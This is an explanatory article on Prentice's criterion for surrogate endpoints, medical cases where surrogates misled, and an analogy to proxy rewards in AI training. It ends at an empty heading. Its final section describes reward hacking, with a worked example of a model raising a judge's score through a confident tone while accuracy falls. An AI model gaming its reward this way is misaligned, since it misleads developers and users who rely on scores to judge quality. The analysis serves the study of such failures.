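# Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints and its use as a model for proxy rewards in AI

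## Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they care about, because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to obtain. Cancer researchers, for example, may record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Prentice's criterion, which the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), is a condition for making this substitution safely. In essence, once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the true outcome. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem because they train and judge those systems on scores that stand in for the quality they want, and some researchers have begun to borrow the medical theory.

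### Trials, endpoints and substitutes

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to groups, called arms, which get either the new treatment or a comparison, such as an older drug or a placebo. Because the arms differ only by chance at the start, the treatment is the likely cause if they later differ by more than luck would plausibly produce. The true endpoint is the outcome that patients and doctors want the treatment to improve, often survival. The null hypothesis for an endpoint is that the treatment makes no difference to it. Researchers reject this hypothesis when their data would be surprising enough if it were true. By convention, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

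In what follows, Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint.

True endpoints are often rare or slow to occur. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, whereas one that counts a more common or earlier event can be smaller and shorter. Prentice notes that this sometimes determines whether a trial is feasible. The true endpoint may also be invasive or expensive to measure. When deaths come long after treatment, other therapies given in the meantime make the comparison less clear. Surrogates are now routine, and Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials have one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate.

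Before 1989, researchers commonly thought that a good correlation with the true endpoint was enough to justify using a surrogate. Prentice's paper appeared that year alongside three others on surrogates, in cancer, heart disease and eye disease. According to a National Academies history of the field, the US Food and Drug Administration prompted the papers by criticizing applications for new heart and cancer drugs that relied on surrogate endpoints. In the cancer paper, Susan Ellenberg and J. Michael Hamilton described a surrogate as an endpoint more readily measured than the one of interest and "sufficiently well correlated with the first to justify its use as a substitute". The heart-disease paper also called for a clear statistical relationship, but warned that this was not enough and that the surrogate should make biological sense too.

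A surrogate can correlate with the true endpoint among patients without showing which treatment is better. In both arms of a cancer trial, patients whose tumours shrink may outlive patients whose tumours do not, even if the drug that shrinks more tumours does not save more lives. In *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, Baker and Kramer (2003) suppose that the surrogate S predicts the true endpoint Y perfectly within each arm, so that each arm's patients lie on a straight line in a plot of Y against S. If the two arms have different lines, comparing average S can still give the wrong answer about average Y. The comparison is safe when the two lines coincide, which is what Prentice's criterion amounts to in this example.

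### The definition and its conditions

Prentice started from the job that a surrogate has to do. A response variable S deserves the name, on his definition, if a test of "the treatment has no effect on S" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on Y". Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write this as an implication that runs both ways:

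P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(Y | Z) = P(Y).

The vertical bar means "given". The left side means that the surrogate has the same distribution whichever treatment patients get, and the right side means that the true endpoint does too.

Researchers can use a surrogate that meets this requirement to determine whether a treatment affects survival, but not necessarily by how much. Prentice considered requiring quantitative information too, but settled for the qualitative link because it would be much easier to apply. Researchers cannot check the definition directly in a new trial without measuring Y, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Prentice therefore looked for conditions on the relationship between S, Y and Z that would make the two tests agree.

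They are easiest to see when the true endpoint is a yes/no outcome such as death within five years. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, worked out this version. The main condition, usually known as Prentice's criterion, is

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S).

Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the risk of death is the same in every arm. The second condition is that the surrogate has prognostic value:

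P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1).

Patients with different surrogate values must, somewhere along the scale, run different risks.

The link between the tests follows from a piece of bookkeeping. The death rate in any arm is an average of the death rates at each value of the surrogate, weighted by how common that value is in the arm:

P(Y = 1 | Z) = sum over s of P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

Under the main condition, Z drops out of the first factor. Patients with the same value of S then have the same risk of death in both arms, so the arms can differ only in the weights, which are the proportions of patients at each value of S. If the treatment doesn't affect the surrogate, the weights are the same too, and so is the death rate. Any real effect on deaths must therefore show up in the surrogate. This half of the argument uses only the main condition.

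The other half, from an effect on S to an effect on Y, needs the surrogate to be prognostic. If every value of S carried the same risk, a drug could move patients freely from one value to another without changing a single death. With a surrogate that takes just two values, such as response and non-response, the bookkeeping reduces to a product:

difference in death rates = (difference in response rates) × (risk in responders − risk in non-responders).

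The second factor is not zero, because the surrogate is prognostic. The left side is therefore zero exactly when the response rates are equal, so the two null hypotheses are equivalent. In *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (2004), Berger stressed that the main condition alone guarantees only that an effect on the true endpoint implies one on the surrogate, and that many readers had also assumed the converse.

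### Tumour response and a toxic drug

Suppose that, in both arms of a trial, 20% of patients whose tumours respond die within the trial period, compared with 60% of those whose tumours do not. The new drug produces responses in 50% of patients and the control treatment in 30%. Deaths are then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40% in the new-drug arm and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48% in the control arm. The 8-point reduction in deaths equals the 20-point gain in response multiplied by the 40-point difference in risk, so a test on tumour response would have led to the right conclusion about deaths.

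Now suppose the drug is toxic and adds the same number of percentage points of risk for everyone who takes it, whether or not they respond to it.

| | New drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths, no toxicity | 40% | 48% |
| Deaths, toxicity adds 8 points | 48% | 48% |
| Deaths, toxicity adds 10 points | 50% | 48% |

At 8 points the benefit and the harm cancel. The drug then has a large effect on response but none on deaths, so the test on response is no longer a valid test for survival. At 10 points the drug kills more patients than it saves, though its response rate is unchanged. A test on response can also miss an effect on survival. If both arms had a response rate of 40%, the test would find no difference, yet deaths would be 54% with the toxic drug and 44% without it.

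Throughout the example, responders in each arm do better than non-responders by the same 40 percentage points, so checking only the correlation between response and outcome would not reveal a problem. But the toxicity violates the main condition, because responders now face a risk of 30% on the new drug and 20% on the control treatment.

Prentice himself wrote that for tumour response to stand in for survival, the treatments must not affect mortality differently by routes that bypass the primary tumour, such as life-threatening toxicity. The condition must also hold among non-responders. If one drug produces more partial shrinkage than the other, patients recorded as non-responders will have different prospects in the two arms. Recording partial response as a separate category may solve this problem. For trials that use cancer recurrence as the surrogate, he similarly suggested recording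 where tumours recur if the sites differ between treatments. But no refinement of the tumour measurement would capture a drug's damage to the heart.

### Outcomes that unfold over time

Prentice's original conditions concern the time until an event, which is how most trials of survival record their results. He stated them in terms of the hazard rate, written λ(t), which is the rate at which events occur at time t among patients who have not yet had one and are still under observation. The surrogate becomes a history, S(t), covering everything measured before time t: all the blood-pressure readings so far, say, or whether and when a tumour responded. The two conditions are then

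λ(t; S(t), Z) = λ(t; S(t)) and λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t).

At every moment of follow-up, surviving patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate regardless of treatment, and that rate must depend in some way on the history. The derivation above applies at each point in time. The first condition is stricter when it must hold throughout follow-up. A drug whose toxicity appears only in the third year violates it, even if patients with the same history have the same death rate in both arms for the first two years.

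Prentice's longest example shows how hard it can be to choose a surrogate that meets his criterion. Some of his colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the endpoint in evaluations of mammography programmes, which otherwise take many years. The main condition has two parts. Among women without an advanced diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer must not depend on screening, so the category has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The death rate must also not depend on screening among women with the diagnosis. This calls for a narrow category, because in a broad one the screened women might have smaller tumours and better prospects. A definition broad enough to meet the first part may therefore be too broad to meet the second. Prentice thought that biology might suggest a workable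 boundary, and that it could be tested on a database with both endpoints.

### Effects that cancel

The two conditions leave one gap, which Prentice closed with an extra restriction. Suppose the surrogate has three values, with a 20% risk of death after complete response, 40% after partial response and 60% after none. In one arm of a trial, every patient has a partial response, so 40% die. In the other, half the patients respond completely and half not at all, so again 40% die. The risk for each category is the same in both arms and differs between categories, so both conditions hold. Yet the treatments have different effects on the surrogate and the same effect on deaths.

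Buyse and Molenberghs built a fuller counterexample with 500 patients in each arm. The surrogate takes three values, at which the risk of the true endpoint is 20%, 50% and 80% in both arms. One arm has 10%, 60% and 30% of its patients at those values, and the other has 30%, 20% and 50%. Both arms therefore have 280 events.

Prentice's restriction is that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk:

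E[λ(t; S(t)) | Z] ≠ E[λ(t; S(t))],

where E stands for the average over the patients still being followed at time t. He expected this to be harmless in most cases, and it often will be. If a drug moves patients only towards values of S with lower risk, nothing can cancel. But he added that anyone who argues from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the true endpoint has to justify the restriction, and that takes knowledge of how risk depends on S.

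This problem cannot arise with a binary surrogate, because a difference in one proportion has nothing to offset it. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore treat Prentice's definition and his operational conditions as equivalent only for binary endpoints. The equivalence needs some care even then, because a single trial can satisfy the definition trivially. If the drug changes both response and survival, as in the 10-point toxicity example above, both null hypotheses are false and the two-way implication holds however the drug affected survival. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) note in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* that applying the definition requires many experiments, with tests on both endpoints in each.

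### The four-part checklist

Later authors usually present Prentice's criteria as four things to verify in a trial that measured both endpoints:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint.
4. Given the surrogate, the treatment has no further association with the true endpoint.

The last two items are Prentice's prognostic condition and his main condition. The first two are included because if the treatment did nothing in a trial, there is no effect for the surrogate to capture. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that these two items require researchers who follow the checklist to discard trials without significant effects, even when the two endpoints behaved as hoped.

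The fourth item is hard to establish because statistical tests are made for rejecting a statement of "no difference", and here the researcher wants to accept one. Failure to find a leftover treatment effect may only mean that the trial was too small to detect it. Freedman and colleagues illustrated this problem with data from a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of the treated men and 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. Adjusting for cholesterol levels one year into the trial halved the estimated effect of the drug, which was then no longer statistically significant. Cholesterol therefore passes the checklist, even though an estimated half of the effect remained unexplained and the 95% confidence interval for the explained share ran from 7% to 591%.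 Freedman and colleagues concluded only that the data were consistent with the criterion. They warned that such weak conclusions may be typical unless the treatment effect is at least four times its standard error, and in this trial it was about twice.

### A surrogate for which treatments?

The main condition includes the treatment, Z, so a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, a series of blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, because those drugs plausibly prevent heart disease by lowering blood pressure. The same readings would be of little use for comparing cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism. Similarly, smoking histories might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but they would not capture the effect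 of a pill meant to prevent the disease. Prentice thought it impractical to search for a measurement that could replace a true endpoint under any treatment.

Prentice allowed that a surrogate might sometimes extend to related treatments. For example, if researchers had established a definition of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate by comparing standard mammography with no screening, it might also work for other screening schedules. They would need to justify that step with biology or other evidence about the new programmes, since the original data don't cover them.

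Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints in this strict sense, because the surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the true endpoint under every treatment being compared. A 2024 guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

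Prentice's evidence was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which enrolled 12,866 American men aged 35 to 57 at high risk of heart disease. Half were assigned to an intensive programme of blood-pressure treatment, advice on giving up smoking and a cholesterol-lowering diet; the rest went to their usual doctors. *Risk factor changes and mortality results* (Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Research Group, 1982) reported that all three risk factors improved more in the programme group over an average of seven years, but the programme did not clearly reduce deaths. Coronary deaths were 17.9 per 1,000 men in the programme and 19.3 under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and deaths from all causes were slightly higher in the programme, at 41.2 per 1,000 against 40.4.

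Prentice suggested that time lags might explain such results. A man whose blood pressure has recently come down may still carry damage from the years when it was high, and treatment may never fully make up for it. The investigators favoured a different explanation, that the measures against smoking and cholesterol may have saved lives in some groups while the blood-pressure drugs harmed certain men with hypertension. If they were right, the trial is a real counterpart of the toxic cancer drug, because the treatment improved the surrogate but did harm in another way.

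The trial may also have had too few deaths to show a real benefit. *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited* (Stamler, Neaton and colleagues, 2012) reports 116 coronary deaths in the programme group and 125 under usual care, which is compatible with anything from a 28% reduction to a 20% increase. Men under usual care had also improved their habits, which narrowed the difference between the groups. The programme group had 14% fewer fatal and non-fatal coronary events combined, a statistically significant difference, but the researchers chose this combined measure after the fact and the trial was not blinded. Mortality after 27 years still did not differ significantly. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against risk factors as surrogates than Prentice took it to be. This does not affect his logical point that better risk factors in one arm do not establish fewer deaths unless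 the same risk-factor history carries the same risk in both arms.

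## Medical surrogates that misled, and why

The prevention trial that made Prentice pessimistic recorded too few deaths to show whether its risk factors were misleading. Cardiologists learned of a much clearer case in August 1989, the year his paper was published.

### Heartbeats, cholesterol and tumour growth

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, mistimed heartbeats, called ventricular premature beats. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with many such beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. Michael Lauer, a cardiologist, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on the reasoning that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Many of them thought it was so obvious that the drugs worked that a placebo trial would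 be unethical.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on all of them. By March 1989 the drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients went on to the randomised comparison with placebo, so everyone in that comparison had already shown the desired response on the surrogate. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

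In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (summarised in NEJM Clinician, 1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Non-fatal events, including repeat heart attacks and rhythm disturbances, were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted those instead of deaths would also have missed the harm.

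These results are incompatible with Prentice's main condition, assuming that more premature beats mean more risk. If patients with the same number of beats had faced the same risk in both arms, suppressing the beats could only have lowered mortality. How the drugs killed people remained unknown.

Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" kind, had fallen by 25%. But that group had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death (95% confidence interval 14%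 to 119%) than the group taking atorvastatin alone. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial was meant to run for 4.5 years but ended after a median of 550 days.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Cholesterol readings do not reflect these effects, which again violates the main condition. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful. Later evidence also suggests that raising HDL may do little for the heart. Evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients but did not reduce cardiovascular events.

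The third case is less clear-cut. Bevacizumab (Avastin) hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. In February 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer, which allows a company to sell a drug on the evidence of a surrogate as long as it confirms the benefit afterwards. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The FDA had relied on the E2100 trial, and Genentech, the manufacturer, then submitted two more, AVADO and RIBBON1. A hazard ratio of 0.48 means that patients on bevacizumab progressed or died at about half the rate of those not on it. The trials' results were as follows:

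| Trial | Chemotherapy given in both arms | Hazard ratio | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | A taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

Pazdur (2010), the FDA's head of cancer drugs, set out the case for withdrawal in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. He pointed out that no breast cancer trial had shown that the drug lengthened survival or improved symptoms. Serious side effects were more common with the drug, and it killed around 1% of the patients who took it. He also suspected that the 5.5 months had been partly luck, because the investigators had stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned events. The ASCO Post reported that advisers to the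 FDA voted 6–0 for withdrawal after a hearing in June 2011, and the agency revoked the approval that November. KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer* quotes the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, as seeing no benefit "that would justify its risks".

Unlike the heart drugs, bevacizumab did not clearly shorten lives. The hazard ratio for death in E2100 was 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.05. The drug's effect on the surrogate did not lead to a clear effect on the true endpoint. Either the delay in tumour growth was too small to lengthen life noticeably, or it did lengthen life but the drug's toxicity cancelled the gain, as in the earlier example of the toxic cancer drug. Only the second explanation would violate the main condition, and we cannot tell from the trials which is correct.

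### Where the causal path goes wrong

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed many such failures and sorted them by the routes through which disease and treatment act. Sometimes the disease causes both the surrogate and the bad outcome, but the surrogate is not on the causal path between them, so changing it does not improve the outcome. This may be true of premature beats if they are mainly a sign of a damaged heart. The evacetrapib result suggests that it is also true of HDL.

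Researchers can also miss a real benefit when the surrogate is on one path to the outcome but the treatment works by another. Interferon gamma protects people with chronic granulomatous disease, whose white blood cells cannot make the superoxide that kills bacteria. In a 1991 trial, 14 of 63 patients on interferon had serious infections, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo, but interferon did not measurably change their superoxide production. A trial with superoxide production as its endpoint would have missed this benefit.

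Finally, a treatment may do harm that is unrelated to the disease process and that the surrogate does not reflect. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure is one example, and the deaths from bevacizumab's side effects are another. One drug can fail in several of these ways at once, as the arrhythmia drugs probably did. If suppressing the beats had merely been useless, as many patients would have died on placebo as on the drugs, so the extra deaths must come from another harm.

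### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the true endpoint, and yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets formal criteria, including statistical criteria of the kind Prentice proposed. This is consistent with the argument above about premature beats, which assumed that risk falls steadily among observed patients as the surrogate improves. Chen and colleagues considered the effect of changing the surrogate, which can differ from the pattern among observed patients or even go in the opposite direction.

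The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources in 2013. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask before trusting a surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm the true endpoint directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the true endpoint go together only because something else causes both?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

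The first two correspond to the toxic drug and the damaged heart. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, add that an unobserved common cause can produce the paradox even when the treatment improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

To illustrate the third source, suppose a blood test reads either good or bad. In 60% of patients, survival is 70% whatever the reading. The other 40% have a 90% chance of survival with a good reading and a 70% chance with a bad one. Without treatment, only this second group has good readings, and overall survival is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%. Now suppose a drug turns every bad reading good and every good reading bad. The share of good readings rises from 40% to 60%, which looks like success, but overall survival falls to 70%. The drug has no side effects. Survival falls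 because the drug improves the reading only in patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, and worsens it in all the others.

### Randomising the treatment does not randomise the surrogate

Prentice's main condition can fail even when a treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* draws this case as a chain, with one arrow from treatment to surrogate, another from surrogate to survival, and none directly from treatment to survival. Randomisation does not decide who responds, so even in this case the responders in one arm may be quite unlike those in the other.

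Suppose half the patients in a trial are robust and half are frail. Tumour response lowers anyone's risk of death by 20 percentage points, and the drug does nothing except produce responses:

| | Response | No response |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients, risk of death | 20% | 40% |
| Frail patients, risk of death | 40% | 60% |

On the control treatment, only the robust patients respond, and 20% of responders die, compared with 60% of non-responders. On the new drug, everyone responds and 30% die. The drug cuts overall deaths from 40% to 30% purely by producing responses. But the main condition fails, because 30% of responders die on the new drug and only 20% on the control treatment. An analyst who compared responders on the two treatments would wrongly conclude that the drug had a hidden toxicity.

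The error can also go the other way. If the drug also lowered everyone's risk by 10 points through a separate mechanism, responders would die at 20% in both arms. The data would satisfy the main condition perfectly, although half of the drug's benefit bypassed the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not equivalent to controlling that value in an experiment, because the comparison ignores the common causes of surrogate and outcome. In this example, researchers could solve the problem by recording frailty at the start and comparing patients who were equally frail, but they cannot do the same for causes they have not measured.

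### How researchers test surrogates

Because Prentice's condition is all or nothing, and a trial can rarely confirm it, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how nearly a surrogate meets it. Their measure is the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect on Y after adjusting for S) ÷ (total effect on Y).

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the effect entirely and 0 if adjustment changes nothing, but it is not really a proportion, because it can fall outside that range. The toxic cancer drug in the earlier example saves 8 patients in 100 by producing responses. If its toxicity kills 4 in 100, the total effect is 4 fewer deaths, while the effect after adjusting for response is 4 more, so response "explains" 1 − (4 ÷ −4) = 200% of the benefit. If the toxicity kills 10 in 100, the figure is −400%, and if it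 kills 8, the total effect is zero and the proportion is undefined. The estimate is also often very imprecise, as it was in the cholestyramine trial. Because the adjustment compares patients with the same surrogate value, frailty and other common causes distort the estimate just as they distort Prentice's condition.

The main alternative uses many trials instead of one. In each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true endpoint, βᵢ. They then plot one against the other and fit a line:

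βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error.

If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the true endpoint. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. A surrogate can have a high trial-level R² but correlate weakly with the true endpoint among patients, or the reverse. Researchers can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which they can confidently predict some benefit on the true endpoint. A company can use this threshold to work out in advance how large a surrogate effect its trial has to show.

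This approach avoids the problem of robust and frail responders, since both αᵢ and βᵢ come from comparing whole randomised arms. It also comes closer to answering the question regulators ask, which is about treatments rather than patients. But it needs many completed trials that measured both endpoints, and these usually tested similar drugs. A line fitted to trials of one class of drugs gives little information about the first drug of a new class, such as torcetrapib.

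### Trusting a surrogate in a new trial

None of these tests guarantees that a surrogate will behave in the next trial as it did in the last. Researchers have therefore recently studied how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change before a treatment that looks good became harmful. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) use a completed study with both endpoints and a new study with only the surrogate. They estimate the average outcome at each surrogate value in each arm of the completed study. They then generate hundreds of altered versions of these curves, apply each version to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculate the resulting treatment effect. The "resilience probability" is the share of versions in which the treatment does harm, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

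The researchers tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The old study had 830 patients and the new one had 352. The surrogate was the change in the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The resilience probability was 0.014, but it depends on how far the researchers allow the curves to deviate, and a single earlier study gives little guidance on that. When they allowed enough deviation, they could no longer rule out harm at their chosen confidence level.

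When there are several earlier studies, the differences between them can show how much variation to expect. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, built a method on this idea and applied it to a schizophrenia trial, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The surrogate was a short symptom scale and the outcome a longer one. They held back the data from two psychiatrists, one whose patients showed the surrogate paradox and one whose patients did not. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for the first and 0.02 for the second, which is the right order, but the standard errors (0.345 and 0.308) were too large to reliably distinguish the two. In their simulations, the estimates could also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. In one setting where the true probability was 8%, a flexible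 curve gave an average estimate of 8% and a straight line gave 84%.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address VanderWeele's third question. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so trial data cannot show whether the people whose surrogate improves are the people who benefit. They score how well the surrogate tracks individual benefit under the least favourable pairing from a range of pairings compatible with the data. If that range includes cases in which surrogate and outcome move in opposite directions, the score shrinks towards zero. Because the method is this cautious, a good surrogate may score poorly.

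The question becomes more pressing as researchers begin to use AI predictions as surrogates in medicine. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Comparing its predictions before and after treatment could give a quick estimate of benefit. Even if the model is accurate in untreated patients, the estimate is valid only if the treatment's full effect on heart failure risk shows up in the recording. Researchers cannot test this without outcomes from treated patients, so Dean and colleagues propose collecting a small number of them and using them to correct the estimate.

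### The case for surrogates

Some surrogates have worked well. Many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks. Perhaps the best example is HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying and destroying the immune system, so they improve survival mainly by lowering viral load. The FDA accepts viral suppression as grounds for full approval, not only accelerated approval. Trials can measure it within a year, whereas AIDS and death are now so uncommon among treated patients that a trial counting them would need to be very large. Viral load does not reflect a drug's side effects, so trials have to record those separately.

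Speed matters most when patients have a fatal disease and no good alternative. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, received accelerated approval because it restored normal blood counts and reduced the number of cells carrying the chromosome abnormality that drives the disease. Long-term studies later confirmed that it prolongs survival, as Hsiao and Parast note. If the FDA had waited for those studies, many patients would have died in the meantime. A fair judgement of surrogates has to count these avoided deaths as well as the deaths that the arrhythmia drugs caused.

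But imatinib is not typical of accelerated approvals in cancer. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, while 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still awaiting a decision. The FDA converted more uses than had shown these benefits largely because it often accepts another surrogate, such as progression-free survival, as confirmation of the first.

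## Proxy rewards as surrogate endpoints

Regulators use a surrogate to judge a drug that already exists. AI developers use scores the same way when they choose between finished models, but they also train models to raise those scores, so the surrogate helps create the treatment it is later used to judge. Prentice's criterion fits the choice between finished models fairly well but offers much less protection in training.

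### Policies, scores and quality

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and each update makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The grades may come from a model that has learned to predict human preferences, from an automatic check such as a software test, or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human expert. These grades are proxy rewards because none of them measures exactly what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts a model towards the outputs with the highest proxy reward while its performance on the true objective gets worse.

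In Prentice's terms, the policy is the treatment Z, the proxy reward is the surrogate S, and the quality that the designers want is the true endpoint Y. The old and new versions of a model are the two arms of the trial. The main condition becomes

E(Y | S = s, Z) = E(Y | S = s) for every score s.

A given score must correspond to the same expected quality under every policy compared. If the old model's answers that score 8 out of 10 are correct 70% of the time, the new model's answers that score 8 must also be correct 70% of the time. Prentice's condition requires the whole distribution of quality at a given score to be the same, but the two conditions are equivalent when an answer is either correct or incorrect.

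The comparison is recent. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (December 2025), Landesberg and Narayan cite Prentice in treating LLM judges' scores as surrogates for expert judgement or user satisfaction, and they warn that the surrogate paradox can reverse a ranking of models. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (October 2026), Schultzberg applies surrogate theory to changes in AI products, treating each change as a trial. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (November 2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues call scores for how an AI agent goes about a task "surrogates in exactly this sense". They test whether the score helps to predict a hidden outcome once the visible result and the cost are known, which is closer to Prentice's requirement that a surrogate be prognostic than to his main condition.

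### A cheap route to high scores

Suppose a judge scores each answer as high or low. Before training, 10% of a model's answers score high, and 90% of those are correct. Of the rest, 20% are correct, so the model is right 27% of the time overall. The developers then train the model on the score, and it learns an easy way to score high, such as using a confident tone. Now 80% of its answers score high. If high- and low-scoring answers were still correct at the same rates as before, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of all answers would be correct, but only 20% are.

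The following table shows one way this could happen, per 100 answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High score, earned honestly | 10 (9 correct) | 10 (9 correct) |
| High score, by the cheap route | almost none | 70 (7 correct) |
| Low score | 90 (18 correct) | 20 (4 correct) |
| All answers | 100 (27 correct) | 100 (20 correct) |

Training has not changed the ten answers that already scored high. It has given a confident tone to 70 answers that used to score low, and has reduced the number of correct ones among them from 14 to 7. Of the 80 answers that now score high, 16 are correct, or 20%, compared with 90% before training, which violates the main condition. Low-scoring answers are also correct 20% of the time, so the score no longer helps predict whether an answer is correct. The toxic cancer drug weakened its surrogate less, because responders still did 40 points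 better than non-responders in both arms.

Prentice suggested splitting a category, such as partial tumour response, that mixes patients with different prospects. That would work here in principle. If the judge recorded the shortcut as a separate category, each category could have the same accuracy under both policies. But the original model hardly ever took the shortcut, so the developers would have almost no data to show that such answers are correct only 10% of the time.

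### Meeting the criterion and failing anyway

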